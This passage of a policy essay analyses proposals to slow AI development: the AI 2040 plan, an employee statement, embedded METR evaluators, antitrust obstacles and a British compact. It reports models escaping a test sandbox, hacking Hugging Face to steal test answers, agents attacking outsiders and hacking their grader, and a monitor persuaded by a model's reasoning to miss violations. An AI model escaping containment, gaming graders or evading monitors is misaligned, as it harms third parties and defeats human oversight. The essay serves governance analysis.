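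Publication makes cheating harder because a cheat can study the habits of a few overworked auditors but cannot predict what thousands of outsiders will look for. It also discourages companies from exploring models whose reasoning people cannot read. Current models reason largely in written text, but a model that reasoned in numbers passed directly from one step to the next might be more efficient and much harder to supervise. Many researchers would prefer to avoid such designs, yet each company has a reason to explore them before its rivals do. If every discovery became public at once, getting there first would bring no advantage, and companies would lose most of their reason to try.

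The supplement compares full transparency with two more secretive arrangements. It estimates that about 67 percent of algorithmic progress would leak to outsiders under full transparency, 47 percent if researchers worked inside a guarded site and auditors published edited reports, and 14 percent if nobody could leave the site. These are very rough guesses by people who say they are not security experts. The AI Futures Project accepts the extra leakage because it fears bad regulation more than secret projects, and regulators would make better decisions if independent scientists could check what companies told them. Some of Kokotajlo's co-authors thought ordinary auditing would probably be enough. Full transparency could also discourage some safety research, since a company that cannot hide an embarrassing test result may prefer not to run the test.

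An agreement needs a way to settle disputes as well as a way to see what rivals are doing. Suppose a Chinese company starts work on AI that learns continuously on the job, and American officials think this would defeat existing safety methods, but China's regulator disagrees. In Kokotajlo's account, the two governments would then argue, offer concessions and threaten tariffs until one gave way. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that the plan has no procedure for making such decisions. One of the plan's authors replied, in the discussion of that critique, that the group had debated how much structure to impose, would welcome a better design, and considered even this loose arrangement a large improvement on the present. That may be true, but the arrangement leaves the most important judgements to bargaining power, whereas the MIRI draft at least sets a numerical limit in advance.

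### What the parties could verify

"AI 2040, Plan A" estimates that about 99 percent of the compute useful for AI progress is in large data centres that governments could declare and inspect. The MIRI draft would similarly have governments register chips. The rest of the compute is in places such as laptops and the servers of small companies. Plan A also estimates that developing and making the first monitoring hardware would cost several billion dollars, and that monitoring would add between 0.1 and 1 percent to the cost of each new data centre.

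Whether 99 percent is enough depends on how fast a secret project could go with the remaining compute. The AI Futures Project estimates that ten times as much compute makes recursive self-improvement about five times as fast. If cutting compute slows it by the same ratio, a project with 1 percent of the compute would be 5 × 5 = 25 times slower, and would need 25 years to do what the open projects could do in one year at full speed. With 5 percent of the compute it would need about eight years, less than the ten-year slowdown. Stolen or published research would shorten both times. The plan can therefore tolerate a few hidden chips, but not a large error in the count.

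Smuggling makes it harder for even an honest government to count its chips. Kokotajlo points out that if China doesn't know where its smuggled chips are, it can't prove that it isn't hiding them, so a deal that both sides want could fail. For this purpose, Beijing's knowledge of where China's chips are matters more than Washington's.

The equipment is also at an early stage. Inspectors would need to confirm that a data centre supposedly serving customers was not secretly training a model. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* describes three ways to be confident of this. A monitor could account for more than 95 percent of the computation, operators could wipe the chips' memory every few minutes, or inspectors could recompute outputs accurately enough that less than 0.01 percent of the channel could carry hidden messages. Its author knew of no prototype that met any of these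 standards. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, adds that the project's own assessment lists core work on inspections and large-scale monitoring as not started or not on track.

Kokotajlo replies that a deal could start without any of this technology. Inspectors could walk into each data centre and check that the chips were cold and switched off, while a crash programme built monitored replacements in six to eighteen months. This is a good answer to the claim that verification is impossible today. But starting this way would require governments to shut down services that millions of people and firms depend on, so the plan probably has little political chance unless cheap monitoring comes first.

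### Permits, growth and the dividend

Change would still feel fast during the slowdown. Once AI can do what experts do, more chips and robots mean more workers, and factories can double this workforce once or twice a year, while a human population takes decades to double. In the scenario, governments become alarmed by the speed of the resulting economic growth and agree to limit it.

The countries confine AI-run industry to special economic zones, monitor those zones as they do the data centres, and require a permit for each new robot or unit of compute. *Plan A by AI 2040*, a review that quotes the details, reports that the countries let robots and compute grow fourfold a year. In 2032 the United States may have 80 million robots and compute equal to five billion H100 chips. Firms want more, so they bid permits up to about $200,000 per robot. Kokotajlo says the overall effect is to hold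 economic growth to about one doubling a year.

The revenue pays for a citizens' dividend, a regular payment to people whether or not they work. At $200,000 each, ten million robot permits would raise $2 trillion, or nearly $6,000 for every American. The United States later pays a smaller dividend to people abroad. Kokotajlo describes the smaller amount as a prediction about politics and would prefer equal payments in the long run.

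No existing economy has grown by 85 percent in a year through automation, and the growth and employment figures depend on the assumption that machines can replace people in nearly all work. According to the review, the limits on robots are likely to slow growth significantly, and the permit price is too low for the demand the scenario assumes. It also describes the limits as the hardest part of the deal to negotiate, which seems right because each country's quota would largely determine its share of the world economy.

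### What a breakdown would do

During the slowdown, algorithms improve slowly but compute keeps accumulating. If the deal then fails, everyone can race with far more hardware than they had when the slowdown began. In Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*, Tom Davidson compares this buildup to stacking dry tinder in the path of a fire.

If compute doubles every year and the deal lasts seven years, the parties will end up with 2⁷ = 128 times as much compute as when they signed. By the AI Futures Project's rule that a tenfold increase in compute gives a fivefold speed-up, recursive self-improvement would then go about thirty times faster. The scenario's own growth figures, as Davidson reads them, give larger increases.

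| When the deal breaks down | Compute compared with the start | Time for a process that would first have taken a year |
|---|---|---|
| At once | 1 | 1 year |
| After seven yearly doublings | 128 | 12 days |
| In the scenario, 2033 | about 100 | 15 days |
| In the scenario, 2040 | about 10,000 | 14 hours |

The shortest times are hard to believe. One reader objected in the discussion under *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* that research needs more than compute. If an experiment takes a week to produce a result, more hardware won't shorten it. But even two months, instead of fourteen hours, would be far too quick for a legislature to respond, and probably for most regulators. Davidson also notes that companies will have published algorithms that governments judged too dangerous to use, and a defector could start using these immediately.

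How much this matters depends on how dangerous the original race was. If that race was almost certain to kill everyone, a faster one could hardly be worse. If it carried a 10 percent risk, partly because compute shortages would have slowed it, a slowdown that removes those shortages could leave the world in more danger than no deal.

### Would a state destroy the data centres?

Plan A proposes what it calls mutually assured compute destruction. New American chips would need a regular code from China to keep working, and new Chinese chips would need one from the United States. As a cruder safeguard, each country would also build its data centres near its rival, with American ones in Mongolia and Chinese ones in Canada, for example. If the deal collapsed, the rival's troops could seize the data centres, or the operators could destroy the chips first. This would carry less risk of a world war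 than missile strikes on data centres in Virginia.

In the seven-year example, destruction would cut compute from 128 units back to 1, and the twelve-day process would again take about a year, or perhaps somewhat less because algorithms would have improved. Alignment research would also have advanced. But the parties would have to destroy more than 99 percent of the machines on which their economies by then depended. Davidson adds that they would have to destroy the chip factories and the robots that could quickly rebuild everything. In effect, each government would be threatening to wreck most of the physical economy, including its own, because the other side would presumably retaliate.

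Davidson doubts that a government would do this, and the comparison with nuclear weapons supports that doubt. Nuclear deterrence works because states fear retaliation if they strike first. Here, the same fear would stop a state from punishing one that cheats. Restarting the race benefits the side that was cheated in Gan's model, but destroying compute may leave that side worse off.

Suppose a government counts a catastrophe as a loss of 100 and the destruction of its AI economy as a loss of 20. Even if the destruction removed the danger completely, the government would gain from it only if it thought the chance of catastrophe was above 20 percent, so a project with a 15 percent chance of killing everyone would go ahead. As the economy came to depend more on AI, the loss from destroying it would grow and the threat would deter less.

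China would have a further reason to hesitate. Both countries would keep their pre-deal chips in storage, out of reach. By Davidson's figures, China would have a little over half as much compute as the United States in 2040, but only a tenth as much if both sides destroyed everything outside storage. The threat is therefore more believable from the United States than from China, although the United States may be more likely to break the deal.

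Kokotajlo replies that the high cost of destruction is deliberate, because states would otherwise threaten it in every dispute over tariffs. He concedes that a future American president might announce that superintelligence was now safe, and that other governments might worry, but not enough to act. Everyone would then have to hope the president was right, though there would have been several more years of safety research than without the plan.

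Davidson suggests programming AI systems to destroy data centres automatically when they detect a violation. This would make the threat more credible, but it would also take one of the plan's gravest decisions away from people. It may be better to follow Davidson's other proposal, to stop building chips and data centres and let algorithms improve slowly instead. If the race resumed, developers would then have little spare hardware to use. The disadvantages are that better algorithms leak to secret projects more easily than hardware does, and that models which reason in readable text need more compute. Kokotajlo calls the proposal a very reasonable alternative. Davidson's strongest argument is that governments could start without new hardware and add some later, but would find it very hard to get rid of hardware they had already built. Starting without new hardware seems safer, since nobody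 knows whether states would carry out the threat to destroy data centres.

### Publishing research and judging conduct

Publishing AI research may also help the people the deal is supposed to restrain. One reader of the AI Futures Project's announcement argued that researchers will probably discover an algorithm efficient enough to produce superintelligence on modest hardware, and that once it is public, nobody can stop people from using it. The reader would rather restrict what researchers may tell each other, as the United States has done with military radar and nuclear weapons.

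Defenders of the plan replied that it also limits how fast companies may develop new algorithms, so there would be fewer to publish. They added that most algorithmic progress, about 90 percent by one estimate in the discussion, only helps projects with a lot of compute. They also argued that secrecy would leave the American and Chinese governments holding the dangerous algorithm, and each could run it without the other's knowledge. These replies work well if progress continues to depend on large data centres. If that changes, publication would be a serious mistake that the plan has no way to undo.

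Counting chips also reveals little about whether people are using them responsibly. An inspector can establish that a data centre contains 10,000 processors, but not that a company has interpreted a safety test honestly or that a regulator was right to accept the result. A training run described as harmless alignment research could be making a model much more capable. Publication makes bad conduct easier to notice, because rival companies have the expertise and a motive to expose each other, but people still have to agree that the conduct is bad. Friedman notes that the parties would also have to trust one another's declarations, the rules for classifying activities and the bodies that settle disputes.

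### Human control when few people work

By 2037 in the scenario, 92 percent of Americans have no job, and Kokotajlo acknowledges that this threatens their political power as well as their wages. The plan's remedies are the dividend and better information. Honest AI advisers would help voters notice when they were losing influence, and published training records would show whether a company or a president had given the models a hidden loyalty. Competition among many similar AI providers would stop any one of them from controlling what people hear.

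These measures would make a secret seizure of power much harder, but they do less to prevent an open one. In the scenario, voters use newly invented lie detectors to question politicians, but Kokotajlo admits that politicians could instead use them to find and remove whistleblowers. The state funds the dividend by selling permits to the owners of machines, so it would no longer need most citizens as workers or taxpayers. Kulveit and colleagues warn of this situation. Whether or not an income can give people lasting political power, a payment that the state can cut protects them less than doing work that the state needs.

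Speed adds to the problem. An economy growing by 85 percent a year would become almost twelve times larger between presidential elections, so voters would be judging a government on how it had handled conditions that largely no longer existed. Kokotajlo expects the period to be "very bewildering and scary". He claims only that power would be less concentrated than under the other plans the group examined, not that it would be less concentrated than it is today.

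### Whether governments would adopt it

The authors' estimates of the chance that governments will adopt Plan A or something like it range from about 5 to 20 percent. Kokotajlo puts the chance of total catastrophe at roughly 15 percent even if they do, though he says others' answers differ. Together, these figures imply a chance of about 4 to 17 percent that governments adopt the plan and the world avoids catastrophe. All of these estimates rest on personal judgements. Kokotajlo compares the plan to playing Russian roulette with everyone, but the group recommends it because it considers the alternatives worse.

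The group has also run about a hundred war games, in which participants play governments, companies and AI systems. In the usual version, leaders often agreed to shut AI down after an AI system had escaped, but by then it was generally too late. About ten games began with the United States and China already wanting a deal like Plan A, so they provide little evidence of whether the two countries would want one. These games ended much better on average, but some still went badly. In roughly two, governments restricted compute without opening up research and made little progress on alignment, and then a new administration lifted the limits and lost control. In another, engineers solved alignment, but the American president became a dictator and divided the world with Xi Jinping.

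Each country would have to give something up. The United States would share its algorithms while keeping more compute than China. Davidson worries that if the deal failed, China would be much better placed to win the race, and that a Chinese victory would probably produce a single global dictator. Kokotajlo thinks Chinese leaders currently believe that time is on their side and would want a deal only if they came to fear losing control of AI or realised they would not catch up.

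The scenario opens with an international deal in 2029, but Kokotajlo now thinks the United States should regulate its own companies first and then ask China to do the same. Negotiations could take too long, and a government that has already restricted its own companies is more convincing when it asks a rival to do so. Chinese developers also learn a great deal from American models, so slowing American companies would slow Chinese ones somewhat, even without an agreement.

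## Developers slowing down together: Pacing the Frontier

American AI companies might also slow down together without waiting for a treaty. On 28 July 2026, 1,224 employees of frontier developers published a statement called *Pacing the Frontier*. They warn that companies may be close to automating AI research, and that capabilities could then grow faster than anyone can understand or control. They also say competition discourages each company and country from slowing down alone. They ask the US government to support an international effort to build the technical and governance tools for pacing AI development. Simon Willison, a software developer and blogger, later reported 1,324 signatures.

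The signatories do not ask anyone to slow down now. In Nolan (2026), *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of them, says that "they don't want a pause" but want the option later. Dean Ball had criticised the 2025 call to ban superintelligence for not explaining how a ban would work. Ball had since joined OpenAI, and signed this statement on the grounds that the world needs a plan for slowing down even if it never uses one.

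*Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, a commentary by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, reproduces a count of the first day's signatories. They made up about 9.8 percent of Anthropic's staff, 3.3 percent of OpenAI's and 1.9 percent of Google DeepMind's. They included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. Anthropic and OpenAI also endorsed the statement as companies. Elon Musk's xAI was absent.

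Nate Soares of MIRI complained that the wording was too soft. Readers can take "emerging risks" to mean models that sometimes escape from a test, or human extinction. Mowshowitz thinks the ambiguity was deliberate and worth it to get the signatures. The drawback is that the signatories agree the tools should exist but have not agreed on what would justify using them.

### The Hugging Face incident

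A week before the statement appeared, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into another company. As Nolan recounts, OpenAI was running a cybersecurity test in a sealed environment on two models, the newly released GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research model. The models reached the open internet through a previously unknown software flaw. They then used stolen login details and further flaws to break into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data, in order to steal the answers to the test. Hugging Face detected and contained the intrusion days before OpenAI linked it to the test. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* names a second victim, Modal Labs, and reports that OpenAI paused its model training in response.

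*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) describes an incident in which many AI agents cooperated in attacks that nobody had asked for, and treats it as a warning for every developer. Some agents sacrificed themselves for the group, and the agents also tried to hack the program that graded them. Nobody was hurt and the economic damage was minimal, but Amodei worries that within six to twelve months a similar swarm could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. That timing is a personal forecast. The incident is good evidence that agents will sometimes attack outsiders to get a better score, but weak evidence of how soon they could do so on that scale.

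### Why slow down now and not in 2023

Amodei's essay, published on 12 September, goes further than the employees' statement by calling for a slowdown now. Companies would keep training models but take enough time to make each one safe, and outside evaluators would confirm that they had done so. Amodei cites the incident and also argues that AI's growing role in building its successors has made progress drastically faster since about the summer of 2026.

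In an earlier call for a pause, the Future of Life Institute published an open letter in March 2023 asking all developers to stop training their most powerful models for six months. Tens of thousands of people signed it, but no company paused. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, says this was because none could be confident the others would follow.

According to Amodei, a pause made little sense in 2023 because nobody could have used the time well. Models could not yet act coherently in the world or deceive people in any significant way, so studying their alignment would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Current models do misbehave in ways that researchers can examine and try to correct.

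This is a good argument about laboratory research, because nobody could have investigated a swarm of deceptive agents in 2023 and today's models can help with the investigation. But it overlooks the other uses of a pause. According to the employees' statement, the world still lacks the tools to slow AI development. Most of those tools can be developed without a more capable model to study. Governments could have spent 2023 designing inspections, training evaluators and clarifying competition law. They might have wasted the time, but they could also waste a pause now.

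*Dario Amodei appelle à ralentir le développement de l'IA* (Puel, 2026) reports a different, more recent objection from Amodei. In January 2026, he still considered a slowdown essentially impossible because autocracies would carry on if democracies held back. The Hugging Face incident makes a slowdown look more valuable but hardly more feasible, since it does not remove that obstacle.

The slowdown would also have to be large. Amodei hopes to gain an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability. If that point is *T* months away at full speed, dividing the pace by *k* adds *T*(*k* − 1) months. In the table, *T* is Amodei's forecast for the botnet, six to twelve months.

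| Time left at full speed | Pace needed to gain one year | Pace needed to gain two years |
|---|---|---|
| 12 months | One half | One third |
| 6 months | One third | One fifth |

Felstead cites an estimate that the length of software tasks AI can complete on its own doubles about every four months. At a third of that pace, it would double once a year. Amodei is therefore right that progress would still seem fast, but companies would have to give up most of their current rate of improvement, a much bigger sacrifice than adding a few weeks of testing before each release.

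### Step one: evaluators inside the companies

Amodei's first step is for each frontier developer to admit embedded evaluators, who are outside inspectors with continuing, employee-like access. They would check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine both its training process and its finished products. Anthropic committed to this without waiting for others. *Divisions emerge in the tech industry over calls for a coordinated AI slowdown* (Huamani, 2026) reports that OpenAI made the same commitment.

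Anthropic has started to carry out its promise. Its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published on 15 October, announced that a team from METR, a Berkeley nonprofit that tests frontier models, now had this kind of access. According to Sizov (2026), a Ukrainian report on the arrangement, six METR researchers have company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk teams, and Anthropic encourages its employees to talk to them as they would to colleagues. METR publishes its own conclusions, which Anthropic cannot veto. Anthropic can remove information in certain categories, such as customer data, legal advice and details of model architecture, but METR may say publicly whether it thinks a removal was justified.

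Evaluators with this access can learn much that outsiders cannot. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) cites a *New York Times* report that OpenAI executives dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. An embedded evaluator might have heard those warnings and published them. The attack itself would have been harder to catch. OpenAI did not connect the intrusion to its own tests until days after Hugging Face had contained it, and an evaluator who relied on OpenAI's monitoring might have done no better.

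The public sees much less than the evaluator. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR was free to state its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. The terms of that assessment let Anthropic remove *any* non-public information, so the narrower categories announced in October may allow more disclosure. But those categories include details of model architecture, which are useful to competitors.

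In August, for example, Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version of the same report, which gave a central estimate of just under 2 and added that the true figure might plausibly exceed it. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. The public statement was accurate but misleading about how close Anthropic was to a factor of 2.

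METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but calls it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. This disagreement with its host is useful evidence of METR's independence, though readers mostly cannot check the judgement for themselves.

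### How far evaluators resemble bank supervisors

Amodei and Anthropic compare the arrangement to banking, where regulators station examiners inside the largest banks. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, calls the comparison a malicious lie. Some METR employees have close social ties to people at AI companies, and METR shares a research centre with some of those companies' staff. METR refuses cash payment from the companies but accepts free use of their models. Gyges also suspects that some of METR's money came indirectly from a funder whose main donors have invested in Anthropic. An accountant with similar ties to a company would probably have to decline to audit it.

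Gyges also considers METR, with about 35 employees, far too small. Anthropic has roughly 5,600 employees, so METR's six evaluators there amount to about one for every 930. This problem is easier to fix, since METR announced in August that it had secured about $71 million in commitments in six months. Anthropic is also working with SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture. But in EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), Irene Solaiman, head of policy at Hugging Face, says that besides numbers, evaluators need expertise and tests that others can repeat.

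The comparison is weakest on authority. Bank supervisors work for the state, which can order a bank to change its conduct, and the bank cannot ask them to leave. METR can publish criticism, but Anthropic decides whether METR stays. In an older note, *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, METR says it had not meant to claim that it audited anything or provided meaningful oversight. Gyges goes too far in accusing Amodei of bad faith, since the essay cites banking only as a precedent for placing inspectors among employees, but is right that an evaluator the company can dismiss gives competitors a weak guarantee. That guarantee is most likely to fail when the company has a lot to lose by slowing down, which is when competitors would need it.

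Embedded evaluators could still make pacing easier. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a slowdown is harder to sustain when progress is hidden. Evaluators at every company could reveal that progress sooner if they were allowed to share their findings with the other companies. A company is unlikely to want its evaluators to share findings unless its rivals accept the same rule, and such a rule would raise competition law questions.

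### Step two: agreements between competitors

In Amodei's second step, companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress. He concedes that some of this is legally difficult and would need government support.

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American competition statute, prohibits agreements that restrain trade. Courts usually weigh the harm an agreement does to competition against its benefits. But they treat a few kinds of agreement as illegal *per se*, so companies cannot defend them by pointing to their benefits. Agreements to restrict output are a standard example. Felstead, who studies competition law at the Center for Law & AI Risk, warns that a coordinated pause could fall into this category, because competitors would be agreeing not to develop or release products.

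The risk depends on the design. In *Coordinated Pausing*, Alaga and Schuett propose that developers test their models for dangerous capabilities. If a model fails, its developer stops work on it and notifies the others, who stop work on similar models until someone has dealt with the danger. The paper describes four versions, which would rank as follows under Felstead's analysis.

| Why the other developers pause | Competition-law risk |
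|---|---|
| Each decides for itself, under public pressure | Low |
| They have promised each other to pause | High |
| Each has a contract with the same auditor, who triggers the pause | Intermediate |
| The law requires it | Mostly removed |

Apart from legislation, the version with the lowest legal risk is the one that failed in 2023. Companies would trust a pause only if it had firm commitments, notification, verification and penalties, but each of these would help a plaintiff prove that the companies had an illegal agreement.

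Safety might not be an accepted defence even if a court did weigh harms and benefits. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), engineers argued that competitive bidding would lead to dangerous buildings. The Supreme Court replied that Congress had already decided in favour of competition. Felstead thinks judges might be more sympathetic to a monitored pause in AI, since a catastrophe would mostly hurt people who had no part in any transaction. But a company would still have to consider the risk of years of litigation and triple damages. A promise by federal officials not to sue wouldn't help much, because it wouldn't bind state attorneys general.

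The law may also discourage more modest cooperation. Felstead (2025) argues in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* that fear of an investigation can deter companies from testing safety together or sharing information about dangers.

Federal agencies could reduce the uncertainty by explaining when they would accept a pause, and they have opened an inquiry into their guidance on cooperation between competitors. A statute requiring developers to stop at specified thresholds would work better, because companies that obey a law are not conspiring. Felstead rightly opposes a general exemption. If a few very large companies could lawfully agree to delay their products, they might also use the agreement to protect their profits, and outsiders would find it hard to tell whether they were doing so.

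### Step three: countries that do not join

The third step is for democratic governments to seek coordination with authoritarian ones, as far as that is possible and verifiable. British-led efforts to bring governments together began later in the autumn. Amodei says the steps need not happen strictly in order, but the second would probably not achieve much for long without the third.

Amodei promises that pacing would not sacrifice the American lead in AI. If the nearest Chinese company is still about six months behind, as Scher and colleagues estimated, Gan's model implies that American companies could stop altogether for about a year before they lost the lead. That is less than the two years Amodei mentions as the upper end, and China might have narrowed the gap since that estimate. To gain more time, the United States would have to persuade China to slow down too, hold it back through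 measures such as export controls, or accept a smaller lead.

### Which companies agree

Within days of Amodei's essay, the leaders of several rival companies had taken positions, which Huamani collected. Sam Altman of OpenAI supports pacing and accepts that safety work will slow progress. He argues that society needs time to protect itself against new capabilities and that competition does not justify recklessness. OpenAI wants mandatory national safety requirements and international rules on when development should slow or stop.

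Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind thinks the direction is right but the details need work. He would set up a standards body modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, which the American securities industry funds to police itself. Industry money would pay for specialists and computing power that a government agency might struggle to afford. Musk wrote that "Dario is right" and would let competitors examine each other's new models for a week or two, since they understand the technology better than officials do and have a motive to find faults. Rivals would put more pressure on a developer than a friendly evaluator would, but they also have a motive to exaggerate.

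Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, welcomes deliberate pacing and embedded evaluators but objects to letting "a handful of entities" control the process. He wants other countries, academics and the wider industry to take part. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, shares the aim of safe development but thinks Anthropic makes the danger worse by treating its model, Claude, too much like a person.

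Meta and Nvidia oppose a coordinated slowdown. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta argues that each company can take the time it needs and already has a strong incentive to do so, because it would be liable for the harm its models cause. Jensen Huang of Nvidia says that market forces are enough and no new laws are needed.

OpenAI's decision to pause training after the Hugging Face incident gives Zuckerberg's argument some support, since no agreement required the pause. But OpenAI acted only after its models had attacked other companies. Liability also gives developers too little reason to avoid the largest disasters, because a company that goes bankrupt pays only part of the cost. Huang's argument has a similar weakness, because customers can reject a product that works badly for them but have little reason to reject one that mainly endangers other people.

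### Whether the leading companies would gain

The companies asking for rules would help write them and might profit from them. The Context's *Dario Rewrites the AI Policy Debate Around 'the Exponential'* (2026) makes this charge about an earlier essay by Amodei, which called for mandatory third-party testing and protection of model weights. Large companies can afford the lawyers and tests, but most publishers of open-weight models, which anyone can download, cannot. A requirement to protect weights is also hard to reconcile with releasing them publicly. The Context faults Amodei for never addressing this. Anthropic says it has never advocated a ban on open-weight models, as Willison notes, but a rule can drive them out of the market without banning them.

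The charge is less convincing when applied to pacing itself. A limit on how fast the best models improve would restrict the leading developers most and let others catch up, unless it also stopped those others from overtaking them. Investors did not seem to expect a windfall. In *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, an analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations, Martin (2026) reports that AI stocks fell after the calls for a slowdown, while Anthropic and OpenAI were both preparing to go public at valuations above a trillion dollars. Martin considers the market's reaction a strong incentive not to slow down.

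The companies therefore stand to gain from some rules and lose from others, and testing requirements deserve more suspicion than a speed limit. Lawmakers could reduce the burden on smaller publishers by paying for their tests or exempting models well below the frontier. They would still have to decide how to treat open-weight models near the frontier, where safety concerns and the leading companies' interests favor the same rules.

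A coordinated slowdown also faces a democratic objection, whatever the motives behind it. If a few executives agree on the pace of AI and choose the people who check it, citizens have more time to respond but no more power over the decision. Jason Wolfe, an OpenAI employee who signed the July statement, argued that democratic processes should set the pace and that the public first needs much better information about what companies are doing. Embedded evaluators could supply some of that information, but only as much as the companies let them publish.

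### What the companies and Washington have done

Nolan reports that in the two months before the employees made their request, the Trump administration had restricted several new models with few clear rules. Anthropic suspended Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for several weeks to comply with export controls, and OpenAI had to delay the full release of GPT-5.6. These measures changed release schedules and affected who could use finished models, but they did not stop the companies from building the next ones.

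Politicians were also considering legislation. Khan (2026) reports in *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* that in the first week of June, the White House issued an executive order on advanced AI, OpenAI published its own plan for federal rules, and Representatives Obernolte and Trahan circulated a bipartisan draft bill. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, from the same month, proposed that federal law require frontier developers to engage independent evaluators. This went further than laws in California and New York, which already required these developers to publish safety frameworks and test results.

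The main federal response to the September calls was a voluntary agreement. On 29 September, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page document that asks each company to accept four layers of checks, including reviews by outside evaluators and independent oversight by its board. President Trump called it "morally binding". Basu describes it as a formal version of industry self-regulation, with only a vague reference to future laws. Amodei called it "a start". Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* (2026) reported that the White House was considering whether to give the accord legal force. Meta and Nvidia could sign without changing their position, since supervision by boards and auditors does not commit a company to any particular speed.

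Amodei's plan has therefore advanced furthest on evaluators, but the change is smaller than it may appear. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a pilot in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI had already given METR access to their most capable internal models. Anthropic has now added offices, continuing access and conversations with staff.

OpenAI's record is mixed. After the incident it shut down and encrypted the research model involved, and Altman later said that OpenAI would delay its stock-market listing until it could "make confident safety decisions". But on the day of the White House accord it presented new products designed to make AI more persistent and independent, and it was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from private investors. OpenAI also promises in its safety policy to pause development if a model reaches a "critical" level of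 risk. Several outside experts told *Fortune* that the Hugging Face incident may have crossed that threshold, but in late July OpenAI had not confirmed whether it had. This illustrates how much a promise to pause depends on who decides whether its conditions have been met.

There is little sign that progress has slowed. On 20 November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, an assessment of publicly available models for METR, that the abilities most useful for AI research were still growing fast and had become harder to measure. Ten weeks is too short to judge Amodei's plan, since models released in the autumn were probably already in development when the essay appeared. Measuring progress may be the more lasting problem. Companies that agreed to limit how fast their models improve would need a shared way to measure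 improvement, and evaluators could not enforce the limit if their tests could no longer detect when a company exceeded it.

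## An agreement among governments: the Manchester Compact

A company can withdraw a voluntary promise, which is one reason some executives who favour pacing have asked governments to set the rules. On 30 November 2026 Andy Burnham, the British prime minister, proposed that governments start by agreeing on the single principle that humans must always retain control over AI systems. In 2027 Britain chairs the G20, a group of large economies that includes the United States and China, and Burnham wants its members to adopt the principle that year in a "Manchester Compact".

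In *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), the Prime Minister's Office lists four guardrails that would give the principle some content:

- Control: AI does what people want, and people can notice when it goes wrong and intervene.
- Transparency: developers tell governments and the public what they know about the risks, and report incidents quickly.
- Independent checks: outside experts can verify that developers are managing those risks.
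- Public benefit: people can trust that AI serves purposes such as science and medicine and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

So far the Compact exists only as this outline. The AI Security Institute, the British government body that tests advanced models, has promised to publish proposed international standards before the G20 meets in Miami on 14 and 15 December. As of 5 December it had not published them.

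Burnham admitted to a parliamentary committee that the world could not wait for the leaders' summit in November 2027, according to The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). Felstead cites an estimate that the software tasks AI can complete on its own are doubling in length every four months. If that continues, they will become eight times as long in the year before the summit.

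### The letter behind the proposal

Burnham was responding to *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026), a four-page letter from the institute's directors, Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell. They write that AI capabilities could, on the current course, advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them, though they "remain highly uncertain" about this. *UK Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Oversight* (Faisal, 2026) quotes them as saying that there are "no known methods" for ensuring that a model consistently does what its developers intend, and no reliable evidence that current techniques would keep more capable systems safe.

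Part of their evidence is how much AI research AI now does. According to a German summary of the letter, ai-monitor's *#waskannschonpassieren* (2026), OpenAI told the institute that each of its researchers directs almost six eight-hour days of work by AI agents per working day, up from half a day at the start of the year. Anthropic reported that AI led 26 percent of its research and development in August, compared with less than 1 percent in February. Both companies' figures are self-reported. The AI Security Institute's *Technical primer*, which accompanied the letter, adds that people still set research priorities and judge which results to pursue, and that progress could slow down as well as speed up.

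The evidence on oversight is more worrying because it describes failures that have already happened. About 30,000 agents work at once on Anthropic's internal platform. An automated monitor flagged around 100,000 of their transcripts, and people read about 50 of those, or one in 2,000. When the institute had GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI's leading model, review another model's behaviour, Astra missed 19 percent of known violations. It missed 51 percent when it could also read the other model's reasoning, which suggests that such reasoning can persuade an AI monitor to drop an objection. In 85 percent of test runs, Astra suspected it was being tested.

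These findings are good evidence that companies already supervise their agents poorly, but weaker evidence that the problem will get worse, since companies could hire more reviewers or build better monitors. The directors' uncertainty is therefore reasonable, and it does not undermine the case for checking what companies do now.

### What a government would have to do

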